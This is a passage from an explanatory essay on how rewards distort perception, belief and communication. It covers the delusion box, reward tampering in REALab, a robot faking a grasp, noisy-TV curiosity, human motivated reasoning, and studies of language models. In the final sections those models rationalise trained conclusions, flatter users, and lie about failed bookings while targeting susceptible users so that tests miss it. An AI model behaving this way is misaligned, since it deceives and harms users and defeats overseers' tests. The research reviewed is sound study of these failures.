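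This calculation assumes that the robot knows about the cloth and allows for it. A robot that treats the blank picture as accurate is worse off, since each picture makes it more confident that the floor is clean. Only another source of information, such as a bump sensor that hits a dropped fork or an owner who complains, can correct either robot. Unlike a person who sees accurate evidence and forms a comforting belief anyway, the robot never sees the evidence.

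### Hibbard's reply: value the world, not the view

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard accepted the argument about the box but blamed the way the agents' utility was defined, since all the agents that used the box drew their utility from observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed drawing it from the agent's model of the world instead. Hibbard gave the example of his dogs, who were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and this made him content. He cared about the dogs as his mental model represented them, which gave him a reason to keep the model accurate.

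Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It infers the most probable model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states of the world that the model contains, most of which it may never see directly. If $z$ is one possible history of those states,

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

The agent averages over everything that might be happening out of sight, weighted by how probable the model makes it.

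One of his two worked examples amounts to a guessing game. A switch in the environment is set randomly to on or off every four time steps. At each step the agent bets on the next setting and gets a utility of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The agent can watch the switch, or override its view and show itself whatever it likes. While it watches, three bets in every four are certain and the fourth is a coin toss, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. With the override permanently on, every bet is a coin toss and the average is 0.5, so the agent leaves the override off.

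The result depends on scoring the bet against the switch's actual setting. If the bet were scored against the agent's observation instead, the agent could show itself the setting it had bet on and score 1 every time.

The agent must also discover that the switch is separate from the picture of the switch. Hibbard explains that it could do so by overriding its view for a step or two and then stopping. The earlier setting then reappears, and since the picture cannot have stored that setting, something other than the picture must have.

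In his other example, the agent has to infer a variable it can never observe from two that it can. The environment follows a fixed rule 99% of the time and departs from it at random the rest of the time. An agent that stopped watching could keep calculating from its last good observation, but its estimate would become less reliable with each step. Accurate estimates raise utility, so the agent keeps observing the environment.

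The proposal requires the designer to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function can only describe the things it refers to, and the agent must later find matches for them in its finished model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the model needs something that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. The description may match nothing, or several things at once, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but does not supply one.

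Matching the description to the wrong part of the model could bring the original problem back. Suppose John Smith wears a medical monitor. A good model of his world contains both his health and the monitor's display, and during training the two nearly always agree. If the description is matched to the display instead of his health, the agent has a reason to tamper with the monitor, even though its model is accurate and its utility function is defined over that model.

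In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) acknowledged that the agent needs an accurate model, but replied that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler disasters. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but it is less convincing for the monitor, because that mistake causes no trouble until the agent can tamper.

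The incentive to keep watching also disappears once an agent has a finished model of a fully predictable environment, because further observation gains it nothing. The agent then has no motive to use the box or to avoid it. Hibbard argued from two examples and did not prove that a broad class of agents would stay out of the box.

### A gripper in front of the camera

A delusion box is an abstraction, but robots have produced something like it in simulation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

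The training method explains how this could earn reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors usually took three to five seconds to answer. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to maximise the reward that the model predicted. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

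$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Suppose people preferred a convincing fake grasp to a visible miss nine times out of ten. In the basic version of the method, the model would fit their choices by scoring the fake ln 9, or about 2.2 units of reward, higher than the miss. As with Eurisko's credit-claiming rule, learning the fake requires no concept of deception, because training makes high-scoring positions more common.

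The human judge misread the scene, whatever the robot's own sensors reported, because a flat image gives little sense of depth. The reward model then learned the judge's mistake. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distance. The lines restored information that the camera angle had hidden, but a different task might hide something else.

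*REALab* offers a way to study such tampering by storing the reward reading in objects the agent can move. Its simulated world records the reward as the distance along one axis between two blocks, a base block and an offset block, and an agent collecting apples can push either one. If the agent moves the offset block, the reading is false only until the system next writes a value. If it moves the base block, every later reading is wrong too, because the system still positions the offset block relative to the base's original location.

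### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent can also starve itself of useful information without falsifying any of it. The best-known case comes from attempts to make programs explore.

Many tasks give no reward until the very end. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built a maze of nine rooms with the goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent that earned reward only at the goal never found it in any trial. The researchers then added a curiosity reward for surprise,

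$$r_t = -\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ condenses the next image into a shorter description. The less probable the agent's own model made the next image, the larger the reward. As the agent gets to know a corridor, its predictions improve, the reward fades, and it moves on. With this bonus, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

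Surprise was a good proxy for progress in many settings. Burda and colleagues tested it in 54 environments, most of them video games, and in the main experiments the agents never received the game score. One version of the curious agent still collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, long rallies create new patterns of bricks, while losing brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to stay alive. The researchers suggest that game designers use novelty to guide players, so seeking novelty often leads to success.

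The maze could also contain a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. If there are eight equally likely channels, even a perfect model can only give each a probability of 1/8. Every press therefore earns the agent log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, however many times it has pressed before, while a corridor it knows perfectly earns it nothing. The images are genuine and the sensors work, but the agent may spend its time on the television, which can teach it nothing, and fail to see the rooms that lead to the goal.

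Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their ordinary games, so they built a maze with this television in it to demonstrate the problem. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers noticed this difficulty soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a reward in 1991. His early remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time. A later remedy was to ignore anything the agent could not affect. This works for a television playing in the background but fails once the agent holds the remote control.

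Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, revived the idea of rewarding improvement, citing evidence that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and another that estimates how large the prediction error was before the latest update. The reward is the difference,

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^{\text{before}}\right] - \varepsilon^{\text{now}},$$

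where $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the mean squared error. Static is as unpredictable after an update as before it, so on average it earns nothing. An unfamiliar corridor earns reward for as long as the predictions keep improving.

In one test, Hou and colleagues gave the agent control over its own measurements. In a simulation of a car in a valley, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the true reading of its position and speed with random numbers. This action is a crude delusion box, although its false readings are random and don't indicate success. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited.

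| What the agent's curiosity rewards | Coverage without the noise action | Coverage with it | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance from earlier observations | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

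Learning progress held up best against the noise, but several other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement-based method under noise is also uncertain, since it rests on five runs whose results varied widely. In the same paper's Atari tests, the method that performed best in ordinary Space Invaders lost its entire score in a version where idling replaced the agent's view with random photographs, while the learning-progress agent lost 3.9%.

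Hou and colleagues describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) works on it by rewarding cumulative improvement in prediction, and tests this approach on a grid that is half learnable and half pure noise. Even a perfect noise filter would not be enough, because learning progress is also a proxy. A vast library of telephone numbers is entirely learnable, so an agent could make steady progress through it without ever leaving the room.

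### Where people look

Reward can make a sight hard for people to ignore even after the reward has stopped. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) demonstrated this in *Value-driven attentional capture* with a visual search task. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* describes the task's design. Participants first looked for a red or green circle among circles of other colours and reported the orientation of a line inside it. Correct answers earned money, and one colour usually brought a larger payment than the other. Then the payments stopped, and participants had to find the one item whose shape differed from the rest. Colour no longer mattered, but a circle in a formerly rewarded colour still drew attention and slowed the search.

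In a follow-up, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, the experimenters told participants to ignore colour, which had become irrelevant. The target was never red or green, though a distractor in one of those colours appeared in half the trials. A brightly coloured item among white ones attracts attention anyway, but it attracted more when its colour had previously been associated with high reward.

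A related experiment, *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, indicates how strong the effect is. A quarter of the trials included a distractor that had once signalled high reward, another quarter included one that had signalled low reward, and the rest included neither. Response times differed clearly among the three conditions (*F*(2, 30) = 16.63, *p* < 0.001). Distractor type accounted for about 53% of the variation in response time that remained after excluding differences between people and the effects of other factors. That estimate is rough because there were only 16 participants. Participants still answered about 90% of trials correctly, so the distractors affected speed more than accuracy.

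The delay can work against a person's interests. In a later version of the task, fast answers earned more money and the distractor's colour showed how large the reward was. Distractors in a colour that signalled a high reward slowed people more, which reduced their earnings on the trials that paid the most.

The reward does not have to be real either. In *Funny money*, Roper and Vecera (2016) told participants in advance that they would receive no money, then used pictures of $5 and $20 bills as rewards. The colours that had led to these pictures still captured attention, even though the participants knew the pictures were worthless. Monopoly money produced the effect too, and two control experiments found no sign that the amount or the idea of money was responsible. Roper and Vecera concluded that the wish to earn cash plays only a minor part and that the look of the bills seems to be enough.

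### Supernormal stimuli

Evolution can build a proxy into perception without any training by reward. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen studied the simple signs that trigger instinctive behaviour in birds. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Given a choice, oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. He called such exaggerated signs supernormal stimuli.

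The usual explanation is that natural selection shaped responses that worked on the eggs and bills birds actually met. A preference for larger eggs does no harm when no real egg is too large to sit on, so selection did not favour an upper limit. When the experimenter offered an artificial egg larger than any real one, the birds preferred that too.

People may respond in a similar way to very sweet food or exaggerated faces, although showing that a human preference has this origin is much harder than testing a gull's response to a painted stick. A stimulus can also attract strong attention without causing craving, which involves a learned drive to seek the stimulus out.

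The oystercatcher could see both eggs accurately, and its own lay within reach while it tried to climb onto the giant one. It had not built the giant egg or interfered with its own eyes.

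## Reasoning: beliefs held because they are rewarding

A shopkeeper can read falling sales figures correctly and still expect a good year because that is more pleasant than expecting a bad one. The shopkeeper has accurate evidence but draws a distorted conclusion from it. Errors of this kind typically persist because correcting them would be unpleasant or bring no reward. In people, the reward for a belief is often a feeling. A program can reach a similar state when training has favoured a conclusion, or when the program gets no reward for checking one.

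### Why a little optimism is cheap

Economists have traditionally argued that people have every reason to hold accurate beliefs, since these lead to the best decisions. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker objected that this holds only if people get no enjoyment from looking forward. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier today, whether or not it happens. A hopeful belief therefore gives pleasure immediately and does harm later, by distorting decisions.

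Their model has two layers. The person takes her beliefs as given and chooses whatever looks best in the light of them. The beliefs themselves are the ones that make her happiest on average over her life, counting both anticipation and results. In a version with two periods, where she looks forward in the first and consumes in the second, Brunnermeier and Parker write her well-being (leaving out a constant) as

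$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}[u(c)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[u(c)].$$

Here $u(c)$ is the utility of what she ends up with. The expectation with a hat uses the probabilities she believes, and the one without uses the true probabilities. The first term is the pleasure of anticipation, and the second is the utility she gets on average.

Suppose she can put part of her savings into a friend's business, which will either double the money she puts in or lose it. The true probability of success is 0.6. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her final wealth, with her savings counted as 1, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If she believes that the probability of success is $q$, she chooses the share $\alpha$ that maximises

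$$q \ln(1+\alpha) + (1-q)\ln(1-\alpha),$$

which gives $\alpha = 2q - 1$. With an accurate belief she invests 20% of her savings. The table compares more hopeful beliefs with the accurate one, in thousandths of a unit of utility.

| Believed probability of success | Share invested | Gain in anticipation | Loss in actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (accurate) | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 22% | 4.3 | 0.2 |
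| 0.70 | 40% | 62.1 | 22.6 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 201.6 | 132.0 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 347.9 | 311.2 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 474.5 | 556.1 |

One percentage point of optimism adds about twenty times as much pleasure as it takes away through worse investing. The loss is small because a curve is almost flat near its maximum, so investing 22% is nearly as good as investing 20%, the best share on the true odds. The pleasure of anticipation keeps rising past the true probability. For a small bias $\varepsilon$, the gain is roughly $0.41\,\varepsilon$ and the loss roughly $2.1\,\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the bias doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. Economists call this a first-order gain and a second-order cost.

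As the bias grows, the loss eventually rises faster than the gain. The gap between the two columns is widest at a belief of about 0.82, so the model predicts that she will settle on that belief. She then invests so much that, given the true odds, she would have been better off in the second period keeping all her savings at home.

The harm from optimism also depends on how strongly her decisions respond to the belief. If she had already committed a fixed sum and could not change it, optimism would do no harm, and her best belief in the model would move towards certainty of success. Multiplying all her utilities by ten multiplies both columns by ten and leaves the best belief at 0.82, so higher stakes alone do not make her more careful. Her beliefs become more accurate when mistakes do more harm relative to the pleasure of hoping. Brunnermeier and Parker note that professional weather forecasters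 and people who set published gambling odds make very accurate predictions.

The model places limits on wishful thinking. A woman with a lottery ticket can believe that her number will come up, but she cannot believe that she will win without a ticket. She must also be unaware of her own bias, or she could work backwards from her hopes to the true odds. Brunnermeier and Parker speculate that people approach a problem with hopeful beliefs, then restrain them by thinking harder, and think harder when they have more to lose.

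A person's hopes depend on what she has staked. In one example, identical investors can buy a risky asset or bet against it, and the true probability of the good outcome is 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of them believe the probability is 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 0.38 and bet against the asset. Nobody holds the accurate belief, and both groups expect to profit. They gamble against one another even though all of them could have earned a safe return.

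Whether this counts as capture depends on the woman's goal. If her goal is her final wealth, it does, because a pleasant feeling has replaced evidence as the basis for her belief. If she also values the months of looking forward, a belief of 0.82 is better for her than an accurate one. Brunnermeier and Parker take the second view, but even by their measure the extra investment only makes her worse off. She would be best off if she could enjoy the hopeful belief and invest as if she did not hold it, but the model rules this out because the same beliefs determine both her enjoyment and her investment.

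### When overconfidence is only apparent

The model shows why a mind might form flattering beliefs. Evidence that people do so has often come from surveys in which most respondents rate themselves above average. In one well-known survey, 77% of Swedish participants considered themselves safer than the median driver in their group. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, showed that such figures can arise even when everybody reasons perfectly.

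They imagine a population divided equally into drivers of low, medium and high skill, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Nobody knows their own skill at first. After one period, 3/5 of the drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, the probability that one of these drivers is highly skilled is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1}{\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{5}} = \frac{5}{9}.$$

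Such a driver has medium skill with probability 1/3 and low skill with probability 1/9. The driver should therefore expect to cause an accident in the next period with probability 2/9, compared with 2/5 for the whole population. All of these drivers are right to rate themselves above average, so 60% of the population does.

The remaining drivers, who have had an accident, should assign a probability of 2/3 to low skill, 1/3 to medium skill and zero to high skill. The average probability of high skill across all drivers is therefore 3/5 × 5/9 = 1/3, exactly the share of highly skilled drivers. The survey seems to reveal an error only because it reduces each person's range of beliefs to a single ranking.

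Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, add that most people rank themselves below average on difficult tasks, and that this too is consistent with rational updating. It is harder to explain both patterns by a general wish to think well of oneself.

Benoît and Dubra note that their argument removes a piece of evidence for overconfidence but doesn't show that people are free of it. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) later designed two experiments that could distinguish real from apparent overconfidence. On easy quizzes, participants ranked themselves more highly than would be possible in a rational population that cared only about money. Some participants might have cared about other things, such as the enjoyment of betting on themselves, and accepted a worse bet as a result. The experiments also don't show why people overrate themselves, since an inflated self-ranking could come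 from faulty calculation as easily as from wishful thinking.

### Good and bad news about oneself

Watching people revise a belief can show more about their motive for holding it. If an experimenter knows how informative a piece of news is, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much people should revise the belief, then check whether people fall short of that amount more often when the news is bad.

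Ten people take an intelligence test, and one of them has no idea where she ranks. She then learns that she scored higher than one of the others, picked at random. A person ranked $r$ from the top beats a random other with probability $(10-r)/9$, so the news makes the higher ranks more likely, and her probability of being in the top half should rise from 1/2 to 7/9. Had she scored lower, it should have fallen by the same amount, to 2/9. If she moves up by the full amount after good news but only halfway down after bad news, differences in the strength of the evidence cannot explain the asymmetry.

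Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people objective information about their own intelligence and beauty and compared their changes in belief with what Bayes' rule prescribes. People followed the rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, their revisions were far less predictable and took too little account of the strength of the evidence. In a control condition, where the information did not concern a valued quality, people responded no differently to upward and downward news. People handle probabilities badly in general, but that should have affected the control condition too, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between good and bad news.

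Eil and Rao's participants did revise their beliefs after bad news, but the revisions varied widely and fit the evidence poorly, so the common summary that people ignore bad news is imprecise. Participants who had received negative feedback were also averse to further information. This aversion protects a flattering belief more thoroughly than biased revision does, because it keeps the person from seeing the next piece of evidence. The effect resembles that of the delusion box, although the person avoids the evidence rather than altering her senses.

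Memory can also help people keep rewarding beliefs. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) tracked people's beliefs over time to study how they keep a good opinion of themselves when feedback contradicts it. Positive feedback had a lasting effect. Negative feedback also changed beliefs at first, so people had evidently understood it, but the effect faded. People recalled positive and negative feedback differently, which helps to explain the fading.

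The example of the ten test-takers shows how much selective memory can distort a belief. Suppose the woman learns that she beat one of three randomly chosen test-takers and lost to the other two. Her probability of being in the top half should fall to about 26%. If she later forgets all three results, it returns to 50%. If she remembers only the win and does not realize she has forgotten anything, it rises to 78%. She has then reasoned correctly from what she remembers, so a better grasp of statistics would not help her.

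Paying people for accuracy reduced the bias in Zimmermann's experiments. Brunnermeier and Parker's model predicts this, because a false belief then costs people money. Since the model has people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the losses it causes, it also predicts how far beliefs should move for a given payment. The finding that incentives reduce bias does not test that prediction.

Selective memory can inflate people's self-image even when they aren't trying to protect it. They may simply enjoy thinking back over their successes. People remember better what they go over often, and if they later treat their memories as a fair sample, they will think too well of themselves. The belief is still a by-product of reward, but the reward comes from remembering the successes rather than from reaching a flattering conclusion.

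Good news alone does not seem to be enough to bias people's reasoning. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments with over 1,500 participants and 5,600 observations on topics such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. Almost everyone prefers one answer on these topics, but the answer does not reflect on the participants. The estimated tendency to trust good news more than bad was zero, with little statistical uncertainty.

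This null result is compatible with the asymmetry in Eil and Rao's experiments, since it concerns beliefs about the world at large and the asymmetry concerns participants' beliefs about themselves. The two findings suggest that a belief distorts inference only if it serves its holder, perhaps by supporting a flattering self-image or a political identity. A voter who dislikes the president, for example, can use a rising murder rate in an argument even though it is bad news about the country. The null result is harder to reconcile with a broad reading of optimal expectations, in which people should overestimate the chance of any pleasant outcome when doing so does them no harm. Brunnermeier and Parker could reply that their model concerns a person's own future, and that a stranger's chance of surviving cancer has little bearing on it.

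### Language models trained towards a conclusion

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens to this reasoning when a model's instructions contradict its training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to favour one kind of answer, then gave it a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite.

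They did this in five settings, using three sets of questions. The first set was 300 harmful requests. The second offered choices between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble, and the third offered choices between a payoff now and a larger one later. They used each set of choices twice, once in each direction.

| What training rewarded | What the constitution later asked for |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Considering the user's intent and the risks, and avoiding harm |
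| Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Recommending the immediate payoff | Recommending the delayed payoff |
| Recommending the delayed payoff | Recommending the immediate payoff |

In each round of training, the model produced 16 responses to every question. For the harmful requests, another copy of the model scored each response from 1, a complete refusal, to 10, full compliance. In the other settings, a response scored 1 if it made the favoured recommendation and 0 otherwise. The researchers kept the best and worst response to each question and adjusted the model to make responses like the best more likely and responses like the worst less likely. They repeated this for ten rounds, by which time the model usually earned the maximum reward. They introduced the constitution only after training, when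 they tested the model on about 60 new questions per setting.

The more training a model had received, the less often it followed the constitution. In its chain of thought, it increasingly reinterpreted the principles so that they seemed to support the answer it had learned to give, rather than setting them aside. One model, told to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff, arguing that the money might not be needed in a year. Another argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism.

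To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, grade each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). They gave the grader the constitution, the question, the reasoning, and a description of warning signs such as vague statements and jumps in logic. Average scores rose during training in all five settings.

One of the authors checked the grader by rating 50 responses from the eighth round of one setting, in which the model had learned to prefer immediate payoffs. The author's and grader's scores matched on 27 responses and differed by at most one point on 46. On one response, the scores were 1 and 5. When the researchers grouped the scores into two categories, 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it comes from one rater who knew the hypothesis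 and from one of the five settings.

The paired settings provide the best evidence that the reasoning came after the conclusion. Given the same kind of choice, a model trained towards safety found reasons for safety when instructed to take risks, and a model trained towards risk did the reverse, so the merits of the options cannot explain both results.

Other parts of the design make the size of the effect hard to judge. In the four settings that involve choices, the prompt asked the model to identify the right answer before going through the principles, an order that encourages justification after the fact. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one pass and so has access to the constitution from the start. When they tried simply telling the model to follow the constitution, it obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less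 smoothly. The grader may also have treated disobedience itself as a sign of bad reasoning, since it could see which principles the answer violated, and the fall in genuine reasoning closely matched the fall in obedience. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary between runs.

The training did not reward excuses. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended on whether the response complied or what it recommended, and there was no constitution to explain away. In the self-grading experiments, by contrast, the false statement itself earned the reward. The most likely explanation in this experiment is that training made one conclusion very probable, so the model still reached it when the prompt required a discussion of contrary principles. Calling this reasoning "motivated" describes where the text leads, and the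 experiment gives no reason to think that the model found one conclusion more pleasant than another.

Howe and Carroll distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written reasoning does not reflect the process that produced the answer. A chain of thought could accurately record a biased process, or it could present a sound argument that had no influence on the answer. Either problem makes it risky to judge a model's behavior by its written reasoning alone.

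Howe and Carroll cite a similar finding by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on examples of harmful answers and found that the models' reasoning came to play down the danger. Williams and colleagues had earlier seen similar justifications from models trained to act unsafely and then asked to explain themselves. It is less clear how much of this carries over to large commercial models. Howe and Carroll find it hard to believe that a leading developer would train a model entirely on data that contradicts its later instructions, and they leave open what would happen if only 5% of the data did. Their questions were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning. A model that needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer may have less freedom to distort them.

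### Planning with a flawed model of the world

A program can also keep a false belief with no training towards a particular conclusion. Many planners learn a model of their surroundings, use it to predict how each possible plan would turn out, and carry out the plan with the best prediction. Write $V(a)$ for the true value of plan $a$ and $\varepsilon(a)$ for the error in the learned model. The planner chooses the plan that maximises

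$$\hat{V}(a) = V(a) + \varepsilon(a).$$

It has no way to separate the two terms, so it favours plans that are good and also plans that the model overrates.

Suppose the cleaning robot compares 100 routes, each truly worth 5 points. Its predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest prediction will average about 7.5, but the route it picks out is still worth only 5. With 10 routes, the highest prediction averages about 6.5, and with 1,000, about 8.2. Comparing more routes therefore widens the gap between predicted and actual value, even though the model is no less accurate.

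So far the robot's forecast is wrong but it loses no points, because all the routes are equally good. It loses points when its model is less reliable in some places than in others. Suppose the 100 routes worth 5 points are familiar, with prediction errors of only 0.1, and there are 100 more routes through rooms the robot has hardly visited, each worth 3 points and predicted with errors of 1. The highest prediction averages about 5.25 among the familiar routes and about 5.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The robot will usually choose an unfamiliar route worth 3, because the larger errors there produce larger overestimates. For example, its model might treat a glass door as an open passage. A planner that searches widely enough will tend to find such a door and choose a route through it.

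Experience can correct this kind of error. When the robot hits the glass, it records a poor result and lowers its prediction. But if it practices only inside the learned model, as some programs do to save time and wear on the robot, it never gets that correction. The door is always open in the model, so every attempt succeeds, and further training makes the policy rely more on the door being open.

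Underestimates can persist even in a robot that learns from everything it does. Suppose a route through the hall is worth 8 points but the model predicts 4, while the usual route reliably earns 5. The robot expects to lose a point by trying the hall and gain nothing in return, so it never goes that way and never collects the observation that would correct the prediction.

A robot that acts on an overestimate soon discovers the error, but it can keep underestimating options it avoids. This is the reverse of the pattern in Zimmermann's experiments, where the flattering errors lasted. Designers can reduce overestimation by subtracting from each prediction a penalty proportional to its uncertainty. A penalty of two standard deviations would lower the estimate for the best unfamiliar route to about 3.5 points and send the robot back to the rooms it knows. It would also lower the estimate for the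 hall, giving the robot even less reason to go there.

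## Communication: saying what earns approval

A model that grades itself can award itself full marks, but a model graded by people depends on their judgement, and telling them something they like is often easier than doing better work. Seeking approval corrupts communication when a speaker says what pleases its listeners instead of what it has found. The speaker may have observed the facts and reasoned about them correctly, and distorted its findings only when reporting them.

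Suppose a closed door has kept the cleaning robot out of the hall, and its reward is the rating its owner gives its evening report. She rates "All clean" 1 and "I missed the hall" 0.4, but she gives a false report 0 if she looks in the hall and catches it. If she checks with probability $p$, the false report earns $1 - p$ on average, so the honest report earns more only if she checks more than 60% of the time. An owner who rates the honest report 0.1 would have to check more than 90% of the time.

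### How ratings shape answers

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to a prompt, people mark the one they prefer, and training reinforces the answers that a reward model predicts people will choose. The robot that held its gripper in front of the camera was trained in much the same way, except that people compared video clips instead of written answers.

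Ratings record which answer a person preferred but not why. If raters like accurate answers and also like being told they are right, training reinforces both accuracy and agreement. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced how a preference for agreement passes from raters into a model. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the predicted reward, and let $\beta$ measure how hard training pushes towards reward. Ideal training produces a model with

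$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The original model agrees in 20% of its answers, and agreeing always earns one unit more reward than correcting the user. Training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises agreement to 40%, and $\beta = 2$ raises it to 65%. Firm knowledge gives a model some protection, since $\beta = 2$ would have raised agreement to only 7% if the original model had agreed 1% of the time.

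Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without making the model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues showed that whether light training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. For example, a model might have ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters choose nine of them over a correction 60% of the time, but they choose the tenth, which is dangerously wrong, only 1% of the time. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so very light training slightly reduces agreement. Heavier training increases it, because once the model stops giving the tenth answer, raters still prefer the other nine to the correction.

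The researchers tested real reward models on factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a reward model then picked the best of several fresh answers, having more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Optimizing for reward can therefore increase either flattery or honesty, depending on what the raters rewarded.

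Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They derive a correction that reduces the reward for agreeing with false claims by just enough to keep such agreement at its original level. They have not tested this correction, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a model could learn to fool.

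### Training on users' feedback

Ethan Perez and colleagues documented sycophancy on a large scale in 2022, using tests written by language models. Shapira and colleagues report that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then found, in human preference data, that raters favoured answers matching a user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. Models can also change their answers when the user states no opinion. In a study by Philippe Laban and colleagues, which *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises, just asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average.

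Paid raters usually judge strangers' conversations. Users judge their own, and a model can learn something about them as they talk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. In four settings, its behaviour changed within a few rounds of training:

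- As a therapist, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine.
- As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, since users could not see the error message.
- As an adviser to people tempted by something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage them and to give appropriate advice to the other 98%, who would not have approved of harmful encouragement. Treating the two groups differently therefore earned the most reward. The result held even when the background notes no longer described susceptible users as gullible or dependent.

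Targeting also hid the problem from standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, on which the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved some test scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

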